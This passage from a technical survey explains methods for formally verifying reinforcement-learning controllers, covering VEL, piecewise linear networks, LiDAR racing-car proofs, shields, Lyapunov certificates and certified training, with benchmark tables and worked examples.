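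Their system, VEL, turns such a failure into a loss that training can reduce. For a requirement such as x₁ ≤ 0.05, the loss of a state is the amount by which it exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't. The loss of a computed set is the largest loss of any state in it, and the loss of a whole run is the largest loss of any of its sets. If the last set extends to x₁ = 0.08 and every other requirement is met, the loss is 0.03. Since the computed sets are over-approximations, a loss of zero proves that the controller meets the requirements.

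This is a form of counterexample-guided training, but the counterexamples are sets rather than single trajectories. The loss therefore includes the verifier's approximation errors. Training can reduce the loss by making the controller safer or by making its behavior easier for the verifier to bound.

Flow\* does not provide gradients, so VEL estimates them. It adds a small random vector to the program's parameters, subtracts the same vector from the original parameters, and verifies both versions. It then moves the parameters towards the version with the lower loss. With N random vectors, each update requires 2N + 1 verifier runs, including one for the current program. If each run took 100 seconds, as it did for a small network on the oscillator, an update would take about five minutes even with N = 1. The final check of the oscillator program took 1.74 seconds.

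Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 tasks, and it produced a verified program for each. Seven initial programs passed their first check. The other seven needed further training, which took 2 to 196 seconds, including all verification. The final check took less than 30 seconds on every task except Mountain Car.

They also trained neural networks on these tasks and tried to verify them with ReachNN\* and Verisig. Neither tool succeeded on four of the tasks. Verisig took 1,512 seconds on the cruise control network, compared with 5.6 seconds for the final check of the program. On Mountain Car, however, the network took 52 seconds and the program took 233. Wang and Zhu explain that VEL isn't yet optimized for plants that switch between several sets of equations, as their Mountain Car model does.

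In three of the tasks, the proof covers unlimited time. For the pendulum, the verifier shows that every trajectory starting with an angle and angular velocity between −0.1 and 0.1 returns to this region by the end of the run and stays safe in between. The same argument then applies to every later run. The pendulum may leave the region during a run, so the region need not be an inductive invariant.

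VEL's loss may stop falling before it reaches zero, in which case there is no proof. A loose verifier can also push training in the wrong direction. Suppose we use VEL's loss to train the controller a = −kx on the plant with next state x + a + w, and a crude verifier adds the ranges of x, a and w separately. For states in [−0.8, 0.8], the computed range exceeds the interval by 0.1 + 0.8k. Training would therefore reduce k to zero, so the controller would do nothing and the state could drift out of the interval. The verifier would never wrongly certify this controller as safe, but training on its output would still lead to it. Flow\* avoids this extreme case because it tracks how the action depends on the state.

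### Networks that output linear formulas

Another approach trains a neural network but replaces it with a simpler controller before verification. VIPER trains an ordinary network and then extracts a decision tree that imitates it, so the tree may act differently from the network. *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) builds the simpler controller's form into the network from the start, so the extracted controller acts the same as the network.

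Their method divides the state space into a grid of boxes. An added first layer replaces the exact state with the limits of the box that contains it. The rest of the network turns these limits into coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ, and the action is

a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the exact state. All states in a box lead to the same coefficients, so the controller is linear on each box. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train it, because it has the same inputs and outputs as an ordinary network.

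After training, a program runs the network once for each box and records the coefficients. In one example, the state has two variables, each between −2 and 2, and a grid divides this region into four boxes. The formula is −0.166 − 1.744x₁ − 1.823x₂ where both variables are negative, and −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂ where both are positive. These formulas give slightly different values at the origin, so the action can jump when the state passes from one box to another. The list of formulas matches the network exactly, so Flow\* can analyze it without approximating the network.

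Network size therefore hardly affects verification time. The next table gives the times in seconds for a test system with three state variables. The tools Polar and Verisig 2.0 verified ordinary tanh networks of the same size.

| Hidden layers | Piecewise linear | Polar | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 100 units | 3.24 | 38 | 157 |
| 4 layers of 200 units | 3.29 | 157 | 1,443 |

Tian and colleagues compared 26 combinations of task and network design across eight control tasks. They verified all 26 piecewise linear controllers. Polar verified 20 of the ordinary networks, and Verisig 2.0, which can't handle ReLU networks, verified nine. The piecewise linear controllers had only a small advantage over some small ReLU networks, which Polar verified in 2 or 3 seconds.

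All three tools computed about equally tight sets on four of the tasks. On others, Polar's sets extended far beyond the simulated trajectories. In a task with a cart and a spring-like oscillation, Verisig 2.0 stopped early because its bounds on the action had reached 10⁷.

The hardest task was a quadrotor with twelve state variables. Polar and Verisig 2.0 completed two steps in two hours. Verifying the piecewise linear controller for 15 steps took 1,054 seconds and gave tight bounds. The proof covers a small set of starting states, in which six variables lie between 0.35 and 0.4 and the other six are zero.

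### Reward and the number of pieces

Tian and colleagues found no sign that simpler controllers perform worse on their eight tasks. Averaged over five training runs, the rewards of piecewise linear controllers rose about as fast as those of ordinary networks and reached similar levels. They also fell by similar amounts when noise disturbed the measured state, even though the action can jump between boxes. Training took 6 to 30 percent longer on the four tasks for which they list training times.

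The evidence for programs is less direct. Wang and Zhu did not compare rewards, but they cite earlier work in which learned programs did as well as neural networks or better. VEL's later updates reduce only the verification loss, so they could lower the reward of a program that initially performed well.

A second objection is that a simple controller may need too many pieces when the state has many variables. Tian and colleagues started with one box and refined the grid until the controller reached a set reward. They did the same for controllers whose action is constant on each box:

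| Task | State variables | Boxes with linear formulas | Boxes with constant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 1 | 412 |

Linear formulas need fewer boxes than constant actions. But the quadrotor controller is a single linear formula for the whole state space, so this result does not show that the method can handle a fine grid in twelve dimensions. The task only required the quadrotor to climb above a given height. Dividing each axis into two parts would have produced 4,096 boxes, and dividing each into four would have produced about 16.8 million.

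Programs avoid part of this growth because they have cuts only where cuts are useful. A program with ten conditions has eleven formulas, however many variables the state has. With twelve state variables and one action, the conditions and formulas together contain 273 numbers. Whether so few formulas are enough depends on the task, and the published tests do not include one that clearly needs many pieces in a high-dimensional state space.

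For small systems, these checks are fast enough to repeat during training, since a thousand checks of 3 seconds each take 50 minutes. For the quadrotor, a thousand checks would take twelve days, even though its controller is as simple as possible, because the plant itself takes a long time to analyze.

Like input splitting, these methods are poorly suited to controllers that steer by camera. A few linear formulas over raw pixels are unlikely to recognize an obstacle.

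## Verifying only the finished controller

A network trained without restrictions can use whatever function works best, including one that reads dozens of sensor values at once. If all training takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, engineers can wait until the end and prove safety only for πₘ, the controller that will run on real hardware.

The weights must then stay fixed after the proof, and the simulator must describe the real plant well enough.

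### A racing car that steers by laser

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, tested the limits of this approach on a network that reads raw sensor data. The network steered the F1/10, a small autonomous racing car with a LiDAR, a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each laser ray it sends out. The network received these distances and set the steering ten times per second, while the throttle stayed constant. The car drove for seven seconds along a hallway and around a right-angle turn, with a top speed of about 2.4 meters per second. The task was to prove that it never came within 0.3 meters of a wall from any starting position in a range 20 centimeters wide.

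The car has only four state variables (two for position, one for speed and one for heading), but the LiDAR makes the problem much harder. When the computed set of states is near a corner, a ray may hit one wall from some of these states and another wall from the rest. The verifier has to follow each combination of walls the rays could hit as a separate path, so its work can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

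Rays that run almost parallel to a wall cause another difficulty. If the wall is 0.75 meters away, a ray at 10 degrees to it travels 4.32 meters, and a ray at 11 degrees travels 3.93 meters. One degree of uncertainty in the heading changes this input by about 39 centimeters. For a ray that hits the wall head-on, the same uncertainty changes the distance by about a tenth of a millimeter.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks, each with two hidden layers, using DDPG and TD3, a more stable variant. They verified them with Verisig, the tool from the Mountain Car experiment. To limit approximation errors, they cut the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimeters wide and used smaller pieces, down to 0.1 centimeters, when a proof failed.

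| LiDAR rays | Units per layer | Algorithm | Networks verified | Average hours per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | DDPG | 2 of 3 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 21 | 128 | DDPG | 2 of 3 | 4.5 to 4.7 |
| 21 | 64 | TD3 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| 21 | 128 | TD3 | 3 of 3 | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| 41 | 64 | TD3 | 1 of 1, except two pieces | 3.3 |
| 41 | 128 | TD3 | 0 of 1 | – |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | TD3 | 0 of 2 | – |

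Ivanov and colleagues concluded that the verifiers of 2020 could handle around 40 rays, while a full scan from this LiDAR has 1,081. They based the figure of 40 on a single network and stopped two of its 100 pieces after 24 hours without a result. At 3.3 hours each, 100 pieces take about 330 hours of computing, although many can run in parallel.

Verifying the network took only 5 to 12 percent of this time for the smaller networks and 17 to 20 percent for the larger ones. The car and the LiDAR accounted for the rest, so even a verifier that handled the network instantly would have reduced the total by a fifth at most.

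Whether a proof succeeded depended more on the training algorithm than on the size of the network. With 21 rays, all six TD3 networks passed with the widest pieces. Two of the six DDPG networks failed even with the narrowest pieces, and three of the other four needed pieces narrower than 0.5 centimeters. In simulation, some of the DDPG networks drove very differently after tiny changes in the starting position. A large network that reacts smoothly can therefore be easier to verify than a small, erratic one.

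The same networks then drove the real car. In a hallway with most reflective surfaces covered, the ten verified 21-ray networks completed 90 of 100 runs without hitting a wall, and the two unverified ones completed 19 of 20. With the surfaces uncovered, the verified networks completed 64 of 100 and the unverified ones 8 of 20. The LiDAR receives no echo from a ray that bounces away, so it registers open space where there is a wall. The model used in the proofs did not include this fault.

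### A separate proof for each kind of track segment

A proof that covers seven seconds and one turn does not cover a whole race. Extending it to a full lap would let approximation errors grow for much longer, and the proof would still apply to only one track. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) instead divides tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, left and right 90-degree turns, and left and right 120-degree turns.

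For each kind of segment, they proved that a car starting in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall. They also checked that every exit region lies inside the entry region of every possible next segment. By induction, the car can safely complete any finite sequence of these segments, even if nobody knows the layout in advance. The entry region works like an inductive invariant, except that the car has to be in it only once per segment, not at every time step.

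The car has to enter a hallway 1.5 meters wide within a strip 8 centimeters across, with its heading off by no more than a quarter of a degree. The proofs used a slightly larger entry region to allow for approximation errors.

A controller with 21 LiDAR rays has to predict from them which segment it is in. A second set of small networks makes this prediction and selects the steering network. The prediction is sometimes wrong, for example when a sharp corner is still out of range, so the proof covers the whole controller, including its wrong predictions.

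Ivanov and colleagues split the entry region for each turn into 1,000 pieces. Each piece took an average of 6 to 7 hours for the 90-degree turns and 11 to 12 hours for the 120-degree turns, and some took more than 60 hours. All four turns required about 36,500 hours of computing, which would be 19 days if spread evenly over the 80 cores of their machine.

Most of this work came from uncertainty about how far the car travels into a new segment before the controller reacts. The controller acts only ten times per second, so the car can travel up to a quarter of a meter in that time. When the analysis ignored this delay, 20 pieces per turn were enough, and the four turns took about 210 hours in total. Allowing for the delay made the proof take about 175 times as much computing time.

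The straights took much less time to verify. The proof shows that the car keeps returning to a small set of positions and headings as it moves forward, so the proof holds for a straight of any length above a minimum.

Dividing the task also made learning easier. Two steering networks were enough, one for 90-degree turns and one for 120-degree turns, because mirroring the inputs handles left turns and the 90-degree network also drives the straight segments. None of the single networks trained on an entire example track completed a lap. A 19-day check is far too slow to repeat during training, but here a single proof covers every track built from the five segments.

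### Extracting a simpler policy from the network

The finished network can also serve as a teacher for a policy that is easier to verify. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree this way. The tree selects an action through a series of simple comparisons, such as whether x is above 0.3.

Suppose the trained controller for the plant with next state x + a + w is a = −0.5x. A decision tree can roughly imitate it by choosing a = −0.3 when x is above 0.3, a = 0.3 when x is below −0.3, and a = 0 in between. For x between 0.3 and 0.8, x + a lies in [0, 0.5]. For x between −0.8 and −0.3, it lies in [−0.5, 0], and in the middle it stays within [−0.3, 0.3]. The disturbance w shifts the state by at most 0.1 in either direction, so these three short calculations prove that the state never leaves [−0.8, 0.8].

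This proof covers only the tree, so the tree has to control the plant instead of the network. The tree may perform worse, since at x = 0.29 it does nothing while the network would push the state back towards zero. Ivanov and colleagues point out that trees and programs typically don't work well with LiDAR data, the kind of input for which a network is most useful.

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, combined extraction and verification, and kept the network. Their algorithm works as follows:

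1. The user chooses a form for the program, such as a linear function of the state with unknown coefficients.
2. A random search adjusts the coefficients until the program acts much like the network in the states that the program itself visits. Unsafe states carry a large penalty.
3. A solver looks for an inductive invariant in the form E(s) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial. E must be positive on all unsafe states and at most zero on all starting states, and it must never increase from one step to the next.
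4. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the algorithm halves the range of starting states around one chosen state and fits a new program for the smaller range.
5. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm picks a starting state that the invariants found so far do not cover and begins again, until none is left.

For example, without the disturbance, E(x) = x² − 0.64 meets the conditions for a = −0.5x. E is at most zero on [−0.8, 0.8], is positive wherever |x| exceeds 1, and never increases from one step to the next because each step halves x.

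The result is a chain of linear programs, each with an invariant that determines when to use it. For the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear test system with position x and velocity y, the first program was a = 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant did not contain the starting state (2.249, 2), so the algorithm added a second program, a = 0.88x − 2.34y. The two invariants together cover all starting states, although neither does alone.

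Zhu and colleagues then use the verified program as a static shield for the network. REVEL needs an engineer to write its first shield, whereas their method derives its shield from the trained network and a model of the plant.

They tested it on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables. Finding a verified program took between 41 seconds and 20 minutes, and training each network had taken 15 to 19 minutes. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, eight of the 15 networks violated the safety property at least once. The shield prevented every violation and increased the running time by 2 to 21 percent. The next table shows five of these eight systems. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

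| System | State variables | Violations without shield | Shield interventions | Settling steps, shielded network | Settling steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

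The program alone was slower than the shielded network on all 15 systems, which is a good reason to keep the network. The shield rarely intervened, replacing only about 2 percent of the actions even on the oscillator, and 74 percent of those interventions prevented an unsafe decision.

Training a network first can make it easier to find a linear program that can be proved safe. Zhu and colleagues tried many times to train a linear controller directly for a pendulum with limited force, without success. When they instead trained a network and then searched for a linear program that imitated it, they quickly found one that worked.

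An existing network can also get a new shield when its environment changes. After the pole on the cart was lengthened by 15 centimeters, computing a new shield took four minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes.

The search for a polynomial invariant limits the method. For the pendulum, the solver found no invariant of degree 2 within two hours, but found one of degree 4 in 23 seconds. For the eight-car platoon, degree 4 took nine minutes and degree 8 exceeded the two-hour limit. The proofs also hold only for a simplified plant, because the method replaces functions such as the sine with polynomial approximations and treats motion as a series of short straight steps.

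### Training on counterexamples

Training can also prepare a network for its final check by concentrating on states that violate the property. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) alternates between a learner, which adjusts the controller, and a search for states on which it fails. Zhu and colleagues' algorithm is a variant in which the counterexamples are starting states without a proof. With a neural controller, the usual loop has four steps:

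1. Train the controller until it meets the condition on a finite set of sample states.
2. Search for a state outside this set that violates the condition.
3. If the search finds one, add it to the set, usually with some of its neighbors, and return to step 1.
4. If it finds none, run a sound verifier. Stop if the verifier proves the condition, and return to step 1 if it finds a counterexample.

Suppose the controller is a = −kx with k = 0.05, and the next state must stay within [−0.8, 0.8]. The controller meets this condition at the samples −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6. It fails only where |x| exceeds 0.737, which is 8 percent of the interval, so a few random samples can easily miss these failures.

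A gradient search finds it at once. Starting from 0.3, the search moves x in the direction that increases the worst next state and ends at x = 0.8, where the next state can reach 0.86. The learner adds 0.8 to the samples and raises k until this state passes too, at k = 0.125. Training usually aims for a small extra margin to allow for the verifier's approximation error.

A gradient search needs only ordinary evaluations of the network and the plant, so it can run in every round. It may miss a violation, but the result is still sound as long as a sound verifier checks the finished controller.

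### A certificate for docking a spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) uses such a loop for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The spacecraft has to reach a square with sides of 0.7 meters while obeying a speed limit that falls as it approaches.

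Simulated dockings took 50 steps or more on average, so analyzing the whole approach would require chaining at least 50 copies of the network. A certificate avoids this. It is a second network, V, that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions for some constants α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β on every starting state.
- V is at least α on every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal with V at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

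V can never rise from β to α along a trajectory, so the spacecraft stays safe. V also has a lower limit and cannot keep falling forever, so the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. The verifier only has to check single steps to prove both properties.

The one-dimensional plant with a = −0.5x has a simple certificate of this kind, V(x) = |x|. Let the goal be [−0.3, 0.3], with β = 0.8 and α = 1. The next state's size is at most 0.5|x| + 0.1, so outside the goal V falls by at least 0.05 per step. A state starting at 0.8 must therefore enter the goal within ten steps. It actually takes at most three, because its size is at most 0.5 after one step, 0.35 after two and 0.275 after three.

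Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and the certificate together until they met every condition on the samples. They then ran Marabou, a sound and complete network verifier. For each counterexample it found, they added nearby points to the samples. Another technique, filtering, fixes V in advance on the goal and the unsafe states, so the second condition holds automatically and there is less to learn during training.

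They made five attempts of up to 12 hours each for every set of starting positions. For starting coordinates between −2 and 2 meters, all five attempts with filtering succeeded, in 1.9 hours on average. Two of five succeeded for the range from −3 to 3, and none for larger ranges. Without filtering, only one attempt succeeded, on the smallest range.

To cover larger areas, they trained a chain of controllers. The first brings the spacecraft from nearby positions to the dock, the next brings it from farther away into the region where the first is proven to work, and so on. A chain of five, covering starting coordinates from −11 to 11 meters, took 5.7 hours to produce. That figure counts only the fastest of five attempts at each stage, so the total computation was several times larger.

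These networks are very small. The controller has two layers of 20 units, and the certificate has two layers of 30. Before any of this training, an ordinary controller with two layers of 64 units docked safely in all 4,000 simulated trials, while one with two layers of 32 was safe in only 5 percent. Mandal and colleagues still chose the smallest networks for which the loop finished in a reasonable time.

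This approach can also require more than one check. Each certificate needed between one and ten rounds of training and verification, and the controller could change in every round. Even ten verifier runs are still far fewer than one after every update.

### Searching during training and proving at the end

The final check can come even later if training relies almost entirely on gradient searches. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, trained controllers this way for a pendulum with limited torque. The closed loop has four state variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller's internal memory.

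They wanted to prove that the pendulum stays within a certain region and that a disturbance d has only a limited effect on its state x. For this they used a storage function V, which is similar to a Lyapunov function but may increase when a disturbance pushes the system. At every step it has to satisfy

V(next state) − V(current state) ≤ γ²|d|² − |x|².

Adding this inequality over all steps shows that the total of |x|² is at most γ² times the total of |d|², plus the initial value of V. A smaller γ therefore gives a stronger guarantee.

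The storage function V is a quadratic function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, multiplied by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 that a neural network computes. V is therefore positive away from the target whatever the network's weights are, so no verifier has to check this.

In each training round, the program draws random states and disturbances, then uses gradients to search for those that violate the conditions most. It keeps the worst ones in a buffer for later rounds. When the search has found no violation for several rounds, the program runs simulations to determine whether the region can grow. Training stops when the region no longer grows.

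The main verification with alpha-beta-CROWN begins only then, although the verifier also runs once beforehand to measure the initial region. The program tries regions of different sizes to find the largest one it can verify. For each candidate, it first uses a gradient search to look for a counterexample, and runs the verifier only if it finds none.

Junnarkar and colleagues also proved stability for a pendulum whose actual torque can differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 percent. In the table below, area refers to the range of angles (in radians) and angular velocities (in radians per second) that the proof covers.

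| Property | Area before training | Area after training | Training time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited effect of disturbances | 8.2 | 12.5 | 6 min | 26 min |
| Stability with uncertain torque | 6.0 | 8.1 | 19 min | 96 min |

An older method, which replaces the nonlinear parts of the system with quadratic bounds, took two seconds but covered areas of only 0.16 and 0.80.

Verification took four to five times as long as training, even though it was run only at the end. Repeating the 26-minute verification after each of 1,000 updates would take about 18 days. In the first experiment, the region where gradient attacks found no counterexamples had an area of 13.1, only slightly more than the 12.5 that the verifier could prove. The attacks were therefore a good guide to what the slower verifier would confirm, at least for this small system.

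The proof leaves out a tiny region around the target, because a Lyapunov function stops decreasing at the target and decreases very little near it. If V(x) = x² and each step halves x, V falls by 0.75x², which is less than one millionth at x = 0.001. Even a slightly loose bound cannot confirm such a small decrease.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) proves stability near the target separately, using a linear approximation of the system and standard optimization methods. An SMT solver checks the rest of the domain. The structure of the networks also guarantees a zero action at the target and keeps every action within the actuator's limits.

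Engineers can use their method without knowing the plant's equations in full. The user supplies a list of functions that may appear in the equations, and the program computes the coefficients from measurements. For a pendulum, the list might contain the sine of the angle, the angular velocity and the applied torque. With perfect measurements, three sufficiently different observations determine the three coefficients. If the data contain errors, the proof has to hold for every model that fits the data. Hu and colleagues then train the controller and the Lyapunov function together, and as training proceeds they add states that strongly violate the conditions.

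### When the final check fails

The main objection to verifying only after training is that engineers may find out late that they have no proof. Five of the 16 networks in the 2020 racing-car study never passed, although the verifier spent up to ten hours on pieces only a millimeter wide. After a timeout, the engineers may have to start again with another random seed, a smaller network or a different algorithm, without knowing whether the next attempt will do better.

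Whether this approach is practical depends on how often the finished network fails verification. With 21 rays, four of six DDPG networks passed, and at that rate a proof would take 1.5 attempts on average. All six TD3 networks passed at the first attempt. These samples are small, but restarting a training run a few times in a simulator takes little computation compared with verifying thousands of intermediate networks. With 61 rays, however, neither network passed, and retraining does not help if the verifier cannot handle the problem.

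Trainers can reduce the risk by considering verification from the start. Ivanov and colleagues penalized sharp steering outside the turns in the reward, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. They did not train networks without the penalty for comparison, so its effect is unknown. Certified training goes further and includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, which moves part of the verification computation back into training.

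A failed check can also leave a useful partial result. If alpha-beta-CROWN cannot prove the pendulum safe in one region, Junnarkar and colleagues' program checks a smaller one, so it usually proves safety for fewer starting states rather than for none. On Mountain Car, an operator could avoid the one starting interval for which Verisig found no proof. This works when the operator controls where the system starts, but a car on a public road can't avoid every situation that lacks a proof.

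If the trained network is too hard to verify, Zhu and colleagues' method can still extract a program from it and use that program as a shield. This works only if a simple program can keep the plant safe and the solver can find an invariant.

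## Verifying the network during training at lower cost

Checks during training can be incomplete as long as a full proof follows at the end. They can use loose bounds, focus on the states that still cause problems, or reuse work from an earlier check. The network then doesn't need a fallback policy or a simpler form, and training can respond to the verifier's results.

In a CEGIS loop, those results are individual counterexamples. A controller may pass at every state a search tries and still take hours to verify, because the training does not keep the verifier's bounds tight. Li and colleagues add that CEGIS typically needs specially designed starting weights.

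### Turning a bound into a loss

Certified training adjusts the weights to improve the verifier's bounds. Bound propagation consists of ordinary operations such as matrix multiplication, so a program can calculate how each weight affects the bounds. Certified training therefore uses the gradient of a guaranteed bound over a whole box of states, rather than the gradient of the output at single states, as ordinary training does.

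For example, suppose the plant with next state x + a + w has the controller a = −kx with k = 0.05, and we want the state to stay in [−0.8, 0.8]. A crude verifier bounds x, a and w separately and adds the bounds. For a box of states from c to d, with c ≥ 0, this gives an upper bound of d − kc + 0.1 on the next state. The loss is the amount by which this bound exceeds 0.8.

| Box | Limit on the next state | Smallest k with zero loss |
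|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.8] | 0.9 | none |
| [0.4, 0.8] | 0.9 − 0.4k | 0.25 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 0.9 − 0.6k | 0.167 |
| [0.7, 0.8] | 0.9 − 0.7k | 0.143 |

On [0, 0.8], the loss is 0.1 for every k, so training has no gradient to follow. If we split this box in half, the lower half passes immediately, and on the upper half the loss falls as k rises, so training increases k to 0.25. Further splits bring the required value closer to 0.125, the smallest k that is actually safe.

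Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, built a training method on this combination of bounds and cuts. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, and want to prove that every trajectory starting where V(x) < ρ converges to the target. This set of starting states is a region of attraction. If x′ is the state after x, they measure the violation at x as

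g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x′)}.

The constant κ sets how fast V must fall, and e(x′) is how far x′ lies outside the box of states under study. Where V(x) is at least ρ, the first term is zero or negative, so the state cannot count as a violation. Where V(x) is below ρ, g(x) is zero only if V falls fast enough and the next state stays in the box. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere by construction, so proving g(x) ≤ 0 on the whole box proves convergence.

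The program divides the box into a set D of smaller boxes and computes an upper bound ḡ(B) on the violation in each box B. The training loss is

L = (1/|D|) Σ [ReLU(ḡ(B) + ε) + λ ReLU(g(x_B) + ε)] + L_region,

where the sum runs over all boxes in D, and x_B is the worst state that a gradient search finds in B. The first term in the sum penalizes boxes without a proof. The second penalizes actual counterexamples, as in CEGIS, but has a weight λ of only 0.0001. The margin ε is also 0.0001.

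Without the last term, L_region, training could reduce the loss by making V large almost everywhere. The region V(x) < ρ, which the proof covers, would then contain almost no states. The program therefore samples random states and penalizes high values of V whenever too few samples lie in the region.

After each pass through D, the program halves every box whose bound is still above zero. It tries a cut along each dimension and keeps the cut that gives the two halves the lowest combined loss. During training, the number of boxes rose from 58,080 to 68,686 on the easiest pendulum task, and from 46,336 to 29 million for a quadrotor with six state variables.

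To save computation, the program bounds the hidden layers with plain intervals and uses the tighter backward method for the final result. Training on the quadrotor took 1.5 hours for at most 15,000 steps, each of which could process 30,000 boxes. The full proof of the finished controller took 49 seconds, so running it after each of 15,000 steps would have taken eight and a half days.

### Verification times after certified training

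Shi and colleagues compared their method with an earlier CEGIS method on the same tasks. All their controllers are small, with two or four layers and eight units per hidden layer. In the next table, "angle only" means that the controller measures the pendulum's angle but estimates its speed. The last quadrotor in the table estimates its state from four simulated LiDAR rays. In both cases, the estimation errors count as additional state variables.

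| System | State variables | CEGIS: training | CEGIS: proof | Certified: training | Certified: proof | Region compared with CEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min | 33 s | 1.7 min | 1.8 s | 2.1 times |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min | 39 s | 3.3 min | 3.0 s | 1.1 times |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 7.3 min | 94 s | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 2.0 times |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.5 h | 49 s | 16 times |
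| Quadrotor with LiDAR | 8 | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 164 times |

Li and colleagues report a fivefold speedup for a 2D quadrotor. Shi and colleagues report larger speedups, with proofs about 80 times as fast for the quadrotor with six state variables and 11 times as fast for the one with eight. The certified controllers also converge from larger regions, so their proofs cover more states.

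These factors exclude training time. For the six-variable quadrotor, training and verification together took slightly longer with certified training than with CEGIS (1.51 hours versus 1.24). For the eight-variable quadrotor, certified training cut the total from 9 hours to 2.8. Certified training moves computation from the final proof into the training loop, which saves time when the final proof would otherwise take most of the time.

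Part of the speedup comes from the boxes rather than the weights, because the final verifier, alpha-beta-CROWN, can start from the boxes already cut during training. Without them, the six-variable proof took 144 seconds instead of 49, and the eight-variable proof was still unfinished after 12 hours. A controller trained on bounds can therefore still be hard to verify from scratch.

### Why a low loss is not a proof

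If every box in D has a bound of zero or less for the same set of weights, those bounds prove the property for those weights. Training rarely ends with every box meeting this condition. The loss is an average, so it can be close to zero while a few boxes still fail. Each gradient step also changes the weights, so a box that passed before the step may fail after it.

In these experiments, between 94 and 99.9993 percent of the boxes had a proof when training stopped. For the eight-variable quadrotor, the remaining 6 percent was more than a million boxes. Alpha-beta-CROWN later proved the property on all of them by cutting them into smaller boxes, examining 2.7 billion boxes in total. The controller had no guarantee of stability until that run succeeded.

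The final proof can also fail. Shi and colleagues suggest training further if it does, because the bounds may still improve, but they acknowledge that a system with too many state variables may remain too hard to verify.

### Checking a finite set of boxes between training rounds

A training program can also run a complete verifier after each round. *Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, makes this practical by training on a finite number of abstract states. Each abstract state is a box, and the network receives only the box's limits, as in Tian and colleagues' piecewise linear controllers. Unlike in those controllers, the network outputs the action itself, so all states in a box lead to the same action.

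To verify such a controller, the program runs the network once for each box it reaches. It then calculates where the plant could go from that box under the chosen action, and draws an arrow to every box that overlaps the result. A standard model checker can test properties such as "the car always reaches the top eventually" on the resulting finite graph. If a property fails, the program halves the boxes in the counterexample and continues training.

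Suppose a controller for our one-dimensional plant takes the action −0.3 throughout the box [0.4, 0.8], and we want to prove that the state eventually falls to 0.4 or below. From this box, the next state lies in [0, 0.6], which overlaps the box. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in the box forever, so the proof fails.

No real trajectory does this. If we cut the box at 0.6, states in the upper half move to [0.2, 0.6], and states in the lower half move to [0, 0.4]. The loop disappears, and the proof succeeds with the same action. Jin and colleagues cut without first checking whether a counterexample is real, because checking would be difficult. This adds some unnecessary rounds of training and verification.

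The tests covered six tasks with two to four state variables. The table compares the method's average verification time per round, in seconds, with the time Verisig 2.0 needed to verify the same property for an ordinary network of the same size. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, and B1 is a small nonlinear test system.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
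|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 layers of 20 units | 89 | 4.6 |
| B1 | 2 | 2 layers of 100 units | 66 | 28 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 2 layers of 16 units | 27 | 46 |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 2 layers of 200 units | 29 | 3,709 |
| Tora | 4 | 3 layers of 100 units | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora | 4 | 3 layers of 200 units | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Network size hardly affects Trainify's verification time, because the verifier only needs the network's action for each box. The number of boxes has a much larger effect. On cart-pole, which has four state variables, each verification of a network with three layers of 64 units took 3,266 seconds, compared with 135 seconds for the training in each round. The proofs for cart-pole and Tora cover only a limited number of steps.

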